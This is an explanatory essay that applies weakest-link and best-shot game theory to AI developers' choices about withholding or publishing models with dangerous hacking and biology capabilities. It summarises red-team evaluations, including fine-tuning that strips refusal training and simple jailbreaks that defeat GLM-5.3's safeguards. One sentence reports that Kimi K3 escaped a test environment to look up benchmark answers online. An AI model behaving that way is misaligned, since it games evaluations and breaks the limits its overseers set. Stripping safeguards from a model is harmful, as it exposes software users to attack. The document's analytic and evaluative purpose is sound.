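# Weakest-link and best-shot structures in AI developers' decisions about dangerous capabilities

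## Dangerous AI capabilities and the choices developers make about them

Some AI models have capabilities that would let a user cause severe harm, and organisations in several countries now have such models. Each organisation decides for itself who may use its model and on what terms. In some of these decisions, a single organisation determines the outcome for everyone, whatever the others do. Economists and game theorists worked out much of the logic of such situations before anyone applied it to AI.

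Suppose five developers each have a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. Four keep their models from the public because they think them too useful to criminals. The fifth puts its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, on a download site. A criminal now needs only the fifth developer's copy, so the other four no longer protect anyone by giving up customers and revenue. If the five were instead deciding whether to scan a piece of shared software and report its flaws for repair, one willing developer would be enough to make everybody safer, and no one would be harmed if the other four did nothing.

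Something close to the first case happened in 2026. The American developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, starting in April. On 14 August the Chinese developer Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that both models were strong at building complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also tested GLM-5.3 and ranked it first among open-weight models for cyber skill.

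### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would let its users, or the model itself, cause severe harm. In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits to applying certain safeguards or limiting access if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and most of the commitments are voluntary. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that nearly all published policies set thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

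Even the people who trained a model are often unsure whether it has crossed a threshold. Tests can establish that a capability is present but are much worse at establishing that it is absent. Zhang, who takes this point from the machine-learning professor David Krueger, gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a modestly funded state weapons programme. Bengio and colleagues describe companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Two careful developers with similar models and similar test results can therefore disagree in good faith about whether their models are dangerous.

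Dangerous capabilities also do not lead directly to harm. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites this as a case where finding the flaw is one of several steps, since the attacker must still set up the site and wait for victims. Defenders can also use the same capability to find flaws and repair them. Those given access to Mythos Preview by Anthropic found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

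### Who holds such models in late 2026

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. Under hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor its use and withdraw it. Open weights alone don't make a model fully open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

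The strongest closed models are American and come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese (Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi). Amazon, an American company, joined them on 1 December 2026 with a model named Ergo. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days before 3 December a closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. The figure was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Ergo. Europe's best-known entrant is Mistral, a French company known for open weights. In mid-2025, the only safety framework Özcan and colleagues could find from Mistral was a scheme for moderating inputs, with no testing for dangerous capabilities.

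General ability is only a rough guide to hacking skill, which several groups have measured directly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI chose two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, as candidates for the leading open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index.

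Z.ai's own figures are more flattering. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks, and it scored below both on a harder test of writing exploits. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still short of the leaders. A lag of around half a year therefore seems the safer estimate. With a lag that short, one or two developers do not remain the only ones able to take a given dangerous step for long, and some of the newcomers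 routinely publish their models' weights.

### What a developer can do with a model, and what it can take back

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model has several options, which differ most in how reversible they are.

A developer can keep the model for its own staff, which leaves every other option open for later. The main exception is theft, because once someone copies the weights, the developer no longer controls who has the model. Internal models are also hard for outsiders to count. Raschka allows that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, with models they never disclosed.

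Developers can also limit access to selected users. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also restricted access to GLM-5.3, but only for the two weeks in which chosen security partners tested it. A developer can end such an arrangement at any time, but it cannot take back what users have already learned, such as a list of unrepaired flaws that would be as useful to a thief as to the firm that compiled it.

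Hosting a model for the public, with safeguards, extends access to anyone with an account. Zhang notes that the provider can still update the safety filters, monitor use, revoke access, or shut the whole system down. It can't take back answers the model has already given, but it can prevent further ones. The provider can also loosen the controls. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) notes that OpenAI made its hosted model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June 2026. Tight controls also hinder defenders. Axios also reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on American models blocked its requests.

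A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up all of these controls, because nobody can recall the copies. Some safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, still apply to the copies, but AISI describes them as often easy to reverse. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

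The developer can still choose what goes into the published version and when to publish it. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It had already removed material on hacking from the training data. Moonshot says this left the model less able to hack (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

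Instead of releasing a model, a developer can also publish how it trained the model, how well the model performs, or which software flaws the model found. Z.ai opened a website in August to disclose such flaws and claimed more than 2,400 of them. Readers cannot unlearn any of this, but a report of a flaw loses most of its value to attackers once the software's maintainers have repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair, while a training method keeps its value. Published weights let more people use one model, whereas a published method helps other organisations build their own and so increases the number of developers facing the same decision.

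### A few notions from game theory

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The people or organisations making these decisions are called players. A player's payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by that player's own standards, including profit, reputation and concern for others.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have an exploit-capable model and choose whether to withhold it or publish the weights. A developer that publishes gains 2 in users and prestige. If either publishes, each developer loses 3 from the attacks that follow. A second publication adds no harm, because criminals already have what they need. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

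| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A publishes** | −1, −3 | −1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. This game has two. If both developers withhold, one that switches to publishing drops from 0 to −1, so neither switches. If both publish, one that switches to withholding drops from −1 to −3, because it still suffers the attacks and also loses its users. Both developers prefer the first equilibrium, but the second can also persist.

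The harm in this example is a public bad, meaning that it falls on everyone, including those who did nothing to cause it. When A publishes and B withholds, B still loses 3. The software users who suffer most of the attacks are not players, and the table includes their losses only to the extent that A and B care about them.

Developers disagree about the size of the publisher's gain, *g*, and the harm to each developer, *h*. Both withholding is an equilibrium only if *h* is at least as large as *g*. A developer that thinks *h* is small, or that open release does defenders more good than harm, will publish even when everyone else holds back. Z.ai argued along these lines, saying, according to Baptista and Chen's news report, that advanced defensive tools should also be available to open-source maintainers and small security teams, not just through a few closed models. Lambert wrote in early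 October that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. At the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous. Zhang, by contrast, observes that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender must cover every route, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers in the short term. A few months of experience is too little to determine *h*, and disclosures are a poor measure of it because they count flaws found rather than harm caused.

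A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Suppose A and B both depend on the same free software library. Either can scan it with its model and report the flaws for repair, at a cost of 1. One scan is enough, and a repaired library is worth 3 to each of them.

| | B scans | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A scans** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
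| **A waits** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does best if it waits while the other scans. This is free-riding, which means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. There are two equilibria in which one developer scans and the other free-rides, but nothing in the game determines which developer free-rides.

If they cannot agree on that, each may end up with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Companies seldom make such decisions at random, and a more natural reading is that the probabilities describe how unsure each is about the other. If A scans with probability *p*, B gets 2 by scanning and 3*p* on average by waiting. B is indifferent between the two when 3*p* = 2, so *p* = 2/3, and the same calculation holds for A. If both scan with probability 2/3, the chance that both wait and the library goes unrepaired is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, even though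 either developer would have gained 2 by scanning.

In both games, one developer's action determines the shared result. Restraint in the first game follows what economists call a weakest-link rule, because the least restrained developer sets the level for all. Repair in the second follows a best-shot rule, because the largest effort determines the result. Many decisions about AI models fit neither rule so neatly. Understanding any of them requires knowing when one developer's choice is enough to settle the outcome, and what changes as more developers become able to make that choice.

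## How separate choices combine: weakest link, best shot and sum

Economists call the function that turns separate choices into one shared outcome an aggregation rule, or a social composition function. For a long time they assumed that this function was addition, so a community's supply of a public good was the total of what its members contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that many public goods work differently and named the weakest-link and best-shot rules.

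Let xᵢ be the amount person i contributes and X the amount everyone then enjoys. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with the defences of a city.

| Rule | Formula | The city's defences |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, whose strength depends on the builders' total effort |
| Weakest link | X = min xᵢ | One wall of uneven height, only as good as its lowest point |
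| Best shot | X = max xᵢ | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea floods the whole island once it tops the lowest dyke, so the least careful inhabitant limits everyone's safety. Best shot applies where a community badly needs one particular prize and any member's effort might win it. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of research, where the greatest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone.

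### Who contributes under each rule

Under the weakest-link rule, no one gains by free-riding. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two people can each give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. If both contribute, each ends up with 1. Someone who leaves the work to the other gets nothing, because the good isn't produced. Mistrust can still prevent contributions, because a lone contributor loses 1. A player who thinks the other is less than 50% likely to contribute will therefore stay out.

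Under best shot, each person would rather leave the effort to others. Summation lies in between, because every contribution helps but each person can cut back when others give more. Hirshleifer therefore expected shortfalls to be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this order in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

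In Varian's model, a system functions with a probability that rises with effort, though each extra unit adds less than the last. Person i gains vᵢ if the system functions and bears a cost of cᵢ for each unit of effort. Each person therefore stops when another unit would cost them more than it brings, and people with a higher ratio of vᵢ to cᵢ stop later. Under summation, the person with the highest ratio would continue after everyone else had stopped, so the others need not contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest contribution, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for all.

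Best shot also leaves a single contributor. Varian takes this to be the person with the highest ratio, but Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, find that it can be someone else. In their example, two people have 8 units of income each, and a person's payoff is the income they keep multiplied by the size of the good. One contributes 4 and gets a payoff of 16, the other contributes nothing and gets 32, and the game does not determine which of them contributes. Both would do better if the one who expected to contribute first transferred 4 units of income to the other, who would then have 12 and contribute 6. The payoffs would rise to 24 for the person who made the transfer and 36 for the person who received it.

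The order of moves also matters. In Varian's model, if people act in turn and can see earlier moves, as developers can see one another's public releases, the weakest-link game reaches its best equilibrium. This happens because the first mover can count on the next to match its effort. Under summation and best shot, the first mover may instead do nothing and leave the work to someone else.

Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links holds best when people want the same amount of protection. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) corrected a diagram from his original paper that shows two people who want different amounts. They end up with the amount preferred by the one who wants less. A higher amount would help one at the other's expense, but some higher amount would be best for the two combined. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*,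 add that if people know only their own costs, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient. Both qualifications apply to developers, who differ in how much harm they expect from a release and rarely know what restraint costs their competitors.

Varian also considers what happens as a group grows. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, the weakest-link result is the same at any size. If people differ, each newcomer may be the least willing so far. Suppose each person's cost of effort is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The highest cost in the group then averages 67 for two people, 83 for five and 95 for 20, so a system that needs everyone's effort becomes less reliable as the group grows. The lowest cost averages 33, 17 and 5 for the same group sizes, so a system that needs only one willing person becomes more reliable. In this model, adding developers weakens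 joint restraint only if their costs or benefits differ.

### Between the pure rules

Few real cases are as strict as Anarchia. Hirshleifer's correction includes a formula for the ground between a sum and a weakest link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, X is the sum. If w₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, X is the smallest contribution. Weights that decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest produce a weaker-link rule, under which low contributions matter most but higher ones still count. For example, with contributions of 1, 2 and 6, the sum is 9 and the weakest link is 1, while weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give 3.5. Weights that increase from the smallest contribution to the largest produce a better-shot rule. Arce and Sandler classify virus protection among networked computers as weaker-link. Their better-shot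 examples include the polio vaccines, where the second-best vaccine still did some good.

Free-riding can return if a weakest-link structure is relaxed slightly, so that effort above the lowest level still has some benefit. In one of Arce and Sandler's games, a unit of effort costs 2. The first unit from either player gives each player a benefit of 3, and a matching unit from the other raises that benefit to 4. If both contribute, each nets 2, but a player who contributes nothing while the other contributes nets 3. In equilibrium, only one player contributes.

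Cornes and Hartley cover the whole range with one formula, which in its simplest form is

X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ = 1, X is the sum of the contributions. As ρ rises without limit, X approaches the largest contribution, and as ρ falls without limit, it approaches the smallest. For one standard type of preferences, they prove that once ρ is high enough, the equilibria are exactly those of pure best shot. In each one, one person contributes and everyone else contributes nothing, even though a second contribution would still add a little to X.

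At the other end of the range, Cornes and Hartley's result is less comforting than Hirshleifer's. The strict weakest-link game has a continuum of equilibria, from zero up to the lowest level that any player would choose alone. Economists have usually assumed that players will reach the best of these. Cornes and Hartley instead follow the single equilibrium of the weaker-link game as its rule approaches the strict weakest-link rule. If each player has 12 units of income and values what is left and the public good equally, the best equilibrium is a contribution of 6 each. Their approach leads to 4 each with two players and 2 each with five, so adding players lowers contributions even when all the players are identical.

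Some outcomes require a certain number of contributors. Engineers call a system k-out-of-n if it works whenever at least k of its n parts work. A textbook chapter on reliability (McGraw-Hill, 2021) treats both extremes as k-out-of-n systems, with every part necessary if k = n and any one part enough if k = 1. An attack that needed two developers' models, one to find a flaw and the other to exploit it, would have k = 2.

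### Restraint and release

Hirshleifer wrote about goods, while most of the worry about dangerous capabilities concerns harms. To get from one to the other, let rᵢ be 1 if developer i holds back and 0 if it releases. The public is protected only if all developers hold back:

protection = min rᵢ

Harm follows if at least one of them releases:

harm = max(1 − rᵢ)

The developer with the smallest rᵢ has the largest 1 − rᵢ, so harm always equals 1 minus protection. If four developers hold back and a fifth releases, the smallest rᵢ is 0, so protection is 0 and harm is 1. A weakest link in restraint is therefore the same structure as a best shot in release.

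In reliability theory, this relation is called duality. A series system works only if every component works, and a parallel system works if at least one does. Huseby and Dahl's University of Oslo lecture slides, *STK3405*, define the dual of a system as one that works exactly when the original would fail if its working and failed components were swapped. The dual of a series system is a parallel one. The same pairing occurs in the theory of conflict. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) studies contests in which defenders are as strong as their weakest member and attackers are as strong as their best.

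A benefit that one developer can supply has the same formula as a harm that one developer can cause. In the shared software library example, let sᵢ be 1 if developer i scans the library and 0 otherwise, so that repair = max sᵢ. But the incentives are opposite. Developers are likely to scan too little, because whoever scans bears the whole cost and shares the benefit, and to release too much, because whoever releases keeps the gain and shares the harm. Hirshleifer's warning about free-riding under best shot therefore applies to scanning but not to release. His optimism about weakest links carries over to restraint only if each developer would lose at least as much from the harm as it would gain by publishing, which is the condition *h* ≥ *g* from the two-developer game.

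Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, distinguishes situations that depend on a single actor from those that depend on a combination of actors. The reckless release and the helpful scan both depend on a single actor. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe safety as a good that companies undersupply because they bear the costs while others share the benefits. They also observe that some safety work advances capabilities. Publishing such work may supply a best-shot good and also spread a dangerous capability.

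Aggregation rules apply to particular acts rather than to broad aims such as "safety" or "non-proliferation". Arce and Sandler list the promotion of nuclear non-proliferation among better-shot goods, which makes sense for diplomacy and enforcement, where the most active state achieves most. Refusing to sell weapon designs has the opposite structure, since one seller is enough to defeat all the refusals. Sandler (2006) includes weapon proliferation among several defence problems in which a different aggregation rule leads to very different policies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar result with a model of competing developers in which a third party can make computing power cheaper for one of them. Depending on how the developers' risks combine, subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious than the rest is the better choice, but subsidising one that is only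 somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm.

### What the number of developers does to the odds

Suppose five developers each independently have a 10% chance of releasing a particular dangerous capability. The probability that all five hold back is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one release. For N developers, each with release probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

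| Developers | At least one releases | At least two release | At least one, if choices are perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | 10% |

To keep the joint chance at 10%, each of ten developers would have to reduce its own to about 1%. The third column shows how much lower the risk would be if harm required two separate releases, though with 20 developers most of that protection is gone.

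Real developers don't all have the same *p*. The general formula multiplies together each developer's chance of holding back and subtracts the product from 1. With four cautious developers at 2% each and one at 30%, the chance that at least one releases is 35%. If the four were certain to hold back, it would fall only to 30%. When one developer is much more inclined to release than the rest, most of the risk lies with that developer, and the number of developers is a poor guide to the total risk.

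Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Developers read the same research, run similar tests and watch one another, and some answer to the same government. If their choices are perfectly correlated, either all release or none does, and the chance of a release is 10% however many developers there are. Real choices are probably partly correlated. If ten developers follow a common judgement half the time and decide independently the other half, the chance is halfway between 10% and 65%, or about 38%. Choices can also be negatively correlated. If each developer released only when none of the others did, the chances would add up, to 50% for five developers.

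If ten developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous capability, they produce one release on average, whether or not their decisions are correlated. With perfect correlation, all ten release it 10% of the time and none do otherwise. Under a best-shot rule for harm, nine of those ten releases add no further harm, so correlation lowers the expected harm even though no developer is more careful. Under summation, each release does its own damage, so the expected total is the same either way.

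When one developer is enough to supply a benefit, correlation between developers' choices makes the benefit less likely. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of scanning a library, there is a 65% chance that at least one will scan it, but if all ten always make the same choice, the chance is only 10%. These figures treat each developer's probability of acting, *p*, as fixed, though in practice it may depend on the number of developers, N. A developer that expects others to scan has less reason to do so itself (the volunteer's dilemma). For harmful releases, *p* can reflect honest misjudgement by well-meaning developers, as in the unilateralist's curse, and not only carelessness or greed.

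### Four questions for classifying a decision

The first question in identifying a decision's structure is whether one act is enough. A single release is enough to enable attacks that use published weights. The harm from AI-written spam is a sum. Each permissive provider adds some spam and none determines the total, so each developer's care reduces the harm a little whatever the others do.

If one act is enough, it matters whether a second adds anything. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. According to Zhang, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, but other leading open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. By that measure, the release added little to what anyone could already download. The first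 open model to reach that level had made the larger difference, so its developer faced a different decision, even if the act looked the same. However, one test can't establish that two models are equally useful to an attacker, since the later one may be cheaper to run or easier to modify. If it is, release follows a better-shot rule for harm, under which the second release still adds something.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the act. A provider can end hosted access but can't recall released weights, so joint restraint lasts only if every developer decides against release each time it reconsiders. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of releasing in any given month, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 70%. A developer that holds back can still release later, which supports Özcan and colleagues' position that developers should defer any open release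 they cannot yet make safely.

Others can offset the act under summation by contributing more, but not under a weakest-link rule. The experiments in *All It Takes Is One* (2021) suggest that this makes weakest-link cooperation fragile. When participants didn't know how much they needed to contribute to reach a target, contributions were unaffected under summation, but the uncertainty was particularly damaging under the weakest-link rule. Non-binding pledges helped under both rules, and helped more under the weakest-link rule.

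Brooks argues that economists have been too quick to assume that nobody can offset a weak link, even on Anarchia. He imagines a square island with two inhabitants, each of whom owns half. If one refuses to build a dyke, the other can stay dry by extending his own along the inner border, which takes three lengths of dyke instead of two. If the neighbour later builds too, the island has five lengths where four would have been enough. Software users can protect themselves similarly when a developer releases a model that finds flaws, by patching their own systems and disconnecting those they can't patch. Each does so at its own expense, duplicating much of the others' work. For users with the staff to do this, a single release no longer determines whether they are safe. A small hospital that relies on old equipment can't protect itself this way, so its safety still depends on the least restrained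 developer.

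## Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights comes closer than any other choice a developer can make to determining the outcome for everyone. The argument that one release is enough to do so has four premises: nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards, anyone can host the files for others, and a second release of an equivalent model adds little. Few people dispute the first premise, or the second for skilled users. But the largest models are harder to host, and two models are seldom equivalent in every respect that matters to an attacker.

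### Copies and safeguards

A download site can delete a file but not the copies that people have already made. Anyone who has a copy can pass it on indefinitely, which is why Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". Licences do little to restore control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted the models anyway. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a restrictive licence. Such terms may restrain a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but they would do little to restrain a criminal.

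Defects discovered after release also remain in the copies people have already downloaded. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August, after its weights were public, for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can retrain the version on its own servers, but people who run their own copies get any correction only if they install it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how well refusal training holds up in gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model. They trained a copy further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, but it still answered difficult science questions as well as before. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training tools, but most don't need to, because volunteers have already published "uncensored"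 versions of many open models. Removing safeguards is itself a best-shot task, since one person who does it well can share the result with everyone else.

Safeguards still stop some casual misuse. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss models scored about 0% because they always refused, while the retrained copy did better than human experts. Someone who asks the official version such a question gets no help, and may not know where to find a modified one. For hacking, there are fewer safeguards to remove. The original gpt-oss-120b never refused a task in OpenAI's hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not keep it from attempting to develop exploits.

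### Hardware and hosting

How useful a published model is to an attacker depends on the hardware needed to run it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. Kimi K3 is far bigger, and few criminals own the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about four bits each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total. Holding the weights alone would take at least 18 of the same 80-gigabyte processors, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for efficient use.

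However, they can rent it. Once the weights are public, any company with enough processors can host the model and sell access to it, and Moonshot prepared the launch with several such companies. Each customer pays little because many share the hardware. Moonshot itself charged $15 per million output tokens (fragments of words).

A host can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse the model. But each host decides how strictly to do this, and an attacker can go to the most permissive one. A very large open model therefore creates a second weakest-link problem, among hosts. Even if every host were careful, governments and well-funded criminal groups could run the model on their own hardware.

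### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI released its first language model openly and its second in stages, starting with a smaller, less capable version. From GPT-3 onwards it kept the weights private (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*), but on 5 August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Because the release would be irreversible, OpenAI tested the most dangerous version an attacker might make from the larger model, as well as the version it meant to publish.

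Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. After removing the refusals, they trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and data collected with experts. They trained another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

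The biology copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. Training on hacking made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and no model succeeded on simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even with this training, the model did not reach the High level in either field.

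This result is an estimate of how dangerous the model was in absolute terms in August 2025. It is less informative about later years because methods for getting more out of the same weights improve. The team lists small training sets and simple tools among the reasons it may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models, at first mainly DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the tests, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both to the comparison. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three other models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The releases by Alibaba and Moonshot had reduced the effect of OpenAI's decision before OpenAI made it.

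The rivals were imperfect replacements for gpt-oss-120b, which did significantly better than all three on a new test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained copies were about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. The other two rivals came out too late for that comparison. However, OpenAI did not retrain the rivals for harmful purposes, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

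They also warned that small additions can accumulate. If six successive releases each raise the best open score on some test by 4 points, no single release looks important, but together they raise it by 24 points. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor while open models went from harmless to dangerous.

### Kimi K3 and the next level of capability

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It kept the promise, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The British and American institutes first published their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

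One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open model most capable of hacking. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The leading closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI also used in its own comparisons, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

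K3's release still mattered even though GLM-5.2 was already available to everyone, because K3 could do things that GLM-5.2 could not. Such gains come quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench. At that point no developer had to decide whether to release a model that could pass it. Developers face the decision again at each new level of capability, even if someone has already released a weaker model.

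### A filter that binds only its maker

Three months later Moonshot faced the decision again with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company found that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among its exercises for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful answers. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

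Moonshot then measured the filter's effect with a test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on many servers. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The filter doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face at the start of November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports.

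OpenAI had tried a milder approach with gpt-oss, cutting several biological datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without these cuts, and found no substantial difference in biology scores. Removing data thoroughly appears to work better than removing part of it, but neither case suggests that a developer can easily produce a model that is excellent at programming and poor at hacking.

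*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the frontier of hacking ability outwards with an open model. By Moonshot's figures, it succeeded. Filtering reduced K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. An attacker who can choose between the two will take the better one. The reduction from 90.5% to 85.7% therefore kept the best open score from rising, but the further reduction to 81% gave no protection against anyone willing to use DeepSeek's model. That further reduction would have mattered only if DeepSeek had filtered its model too.

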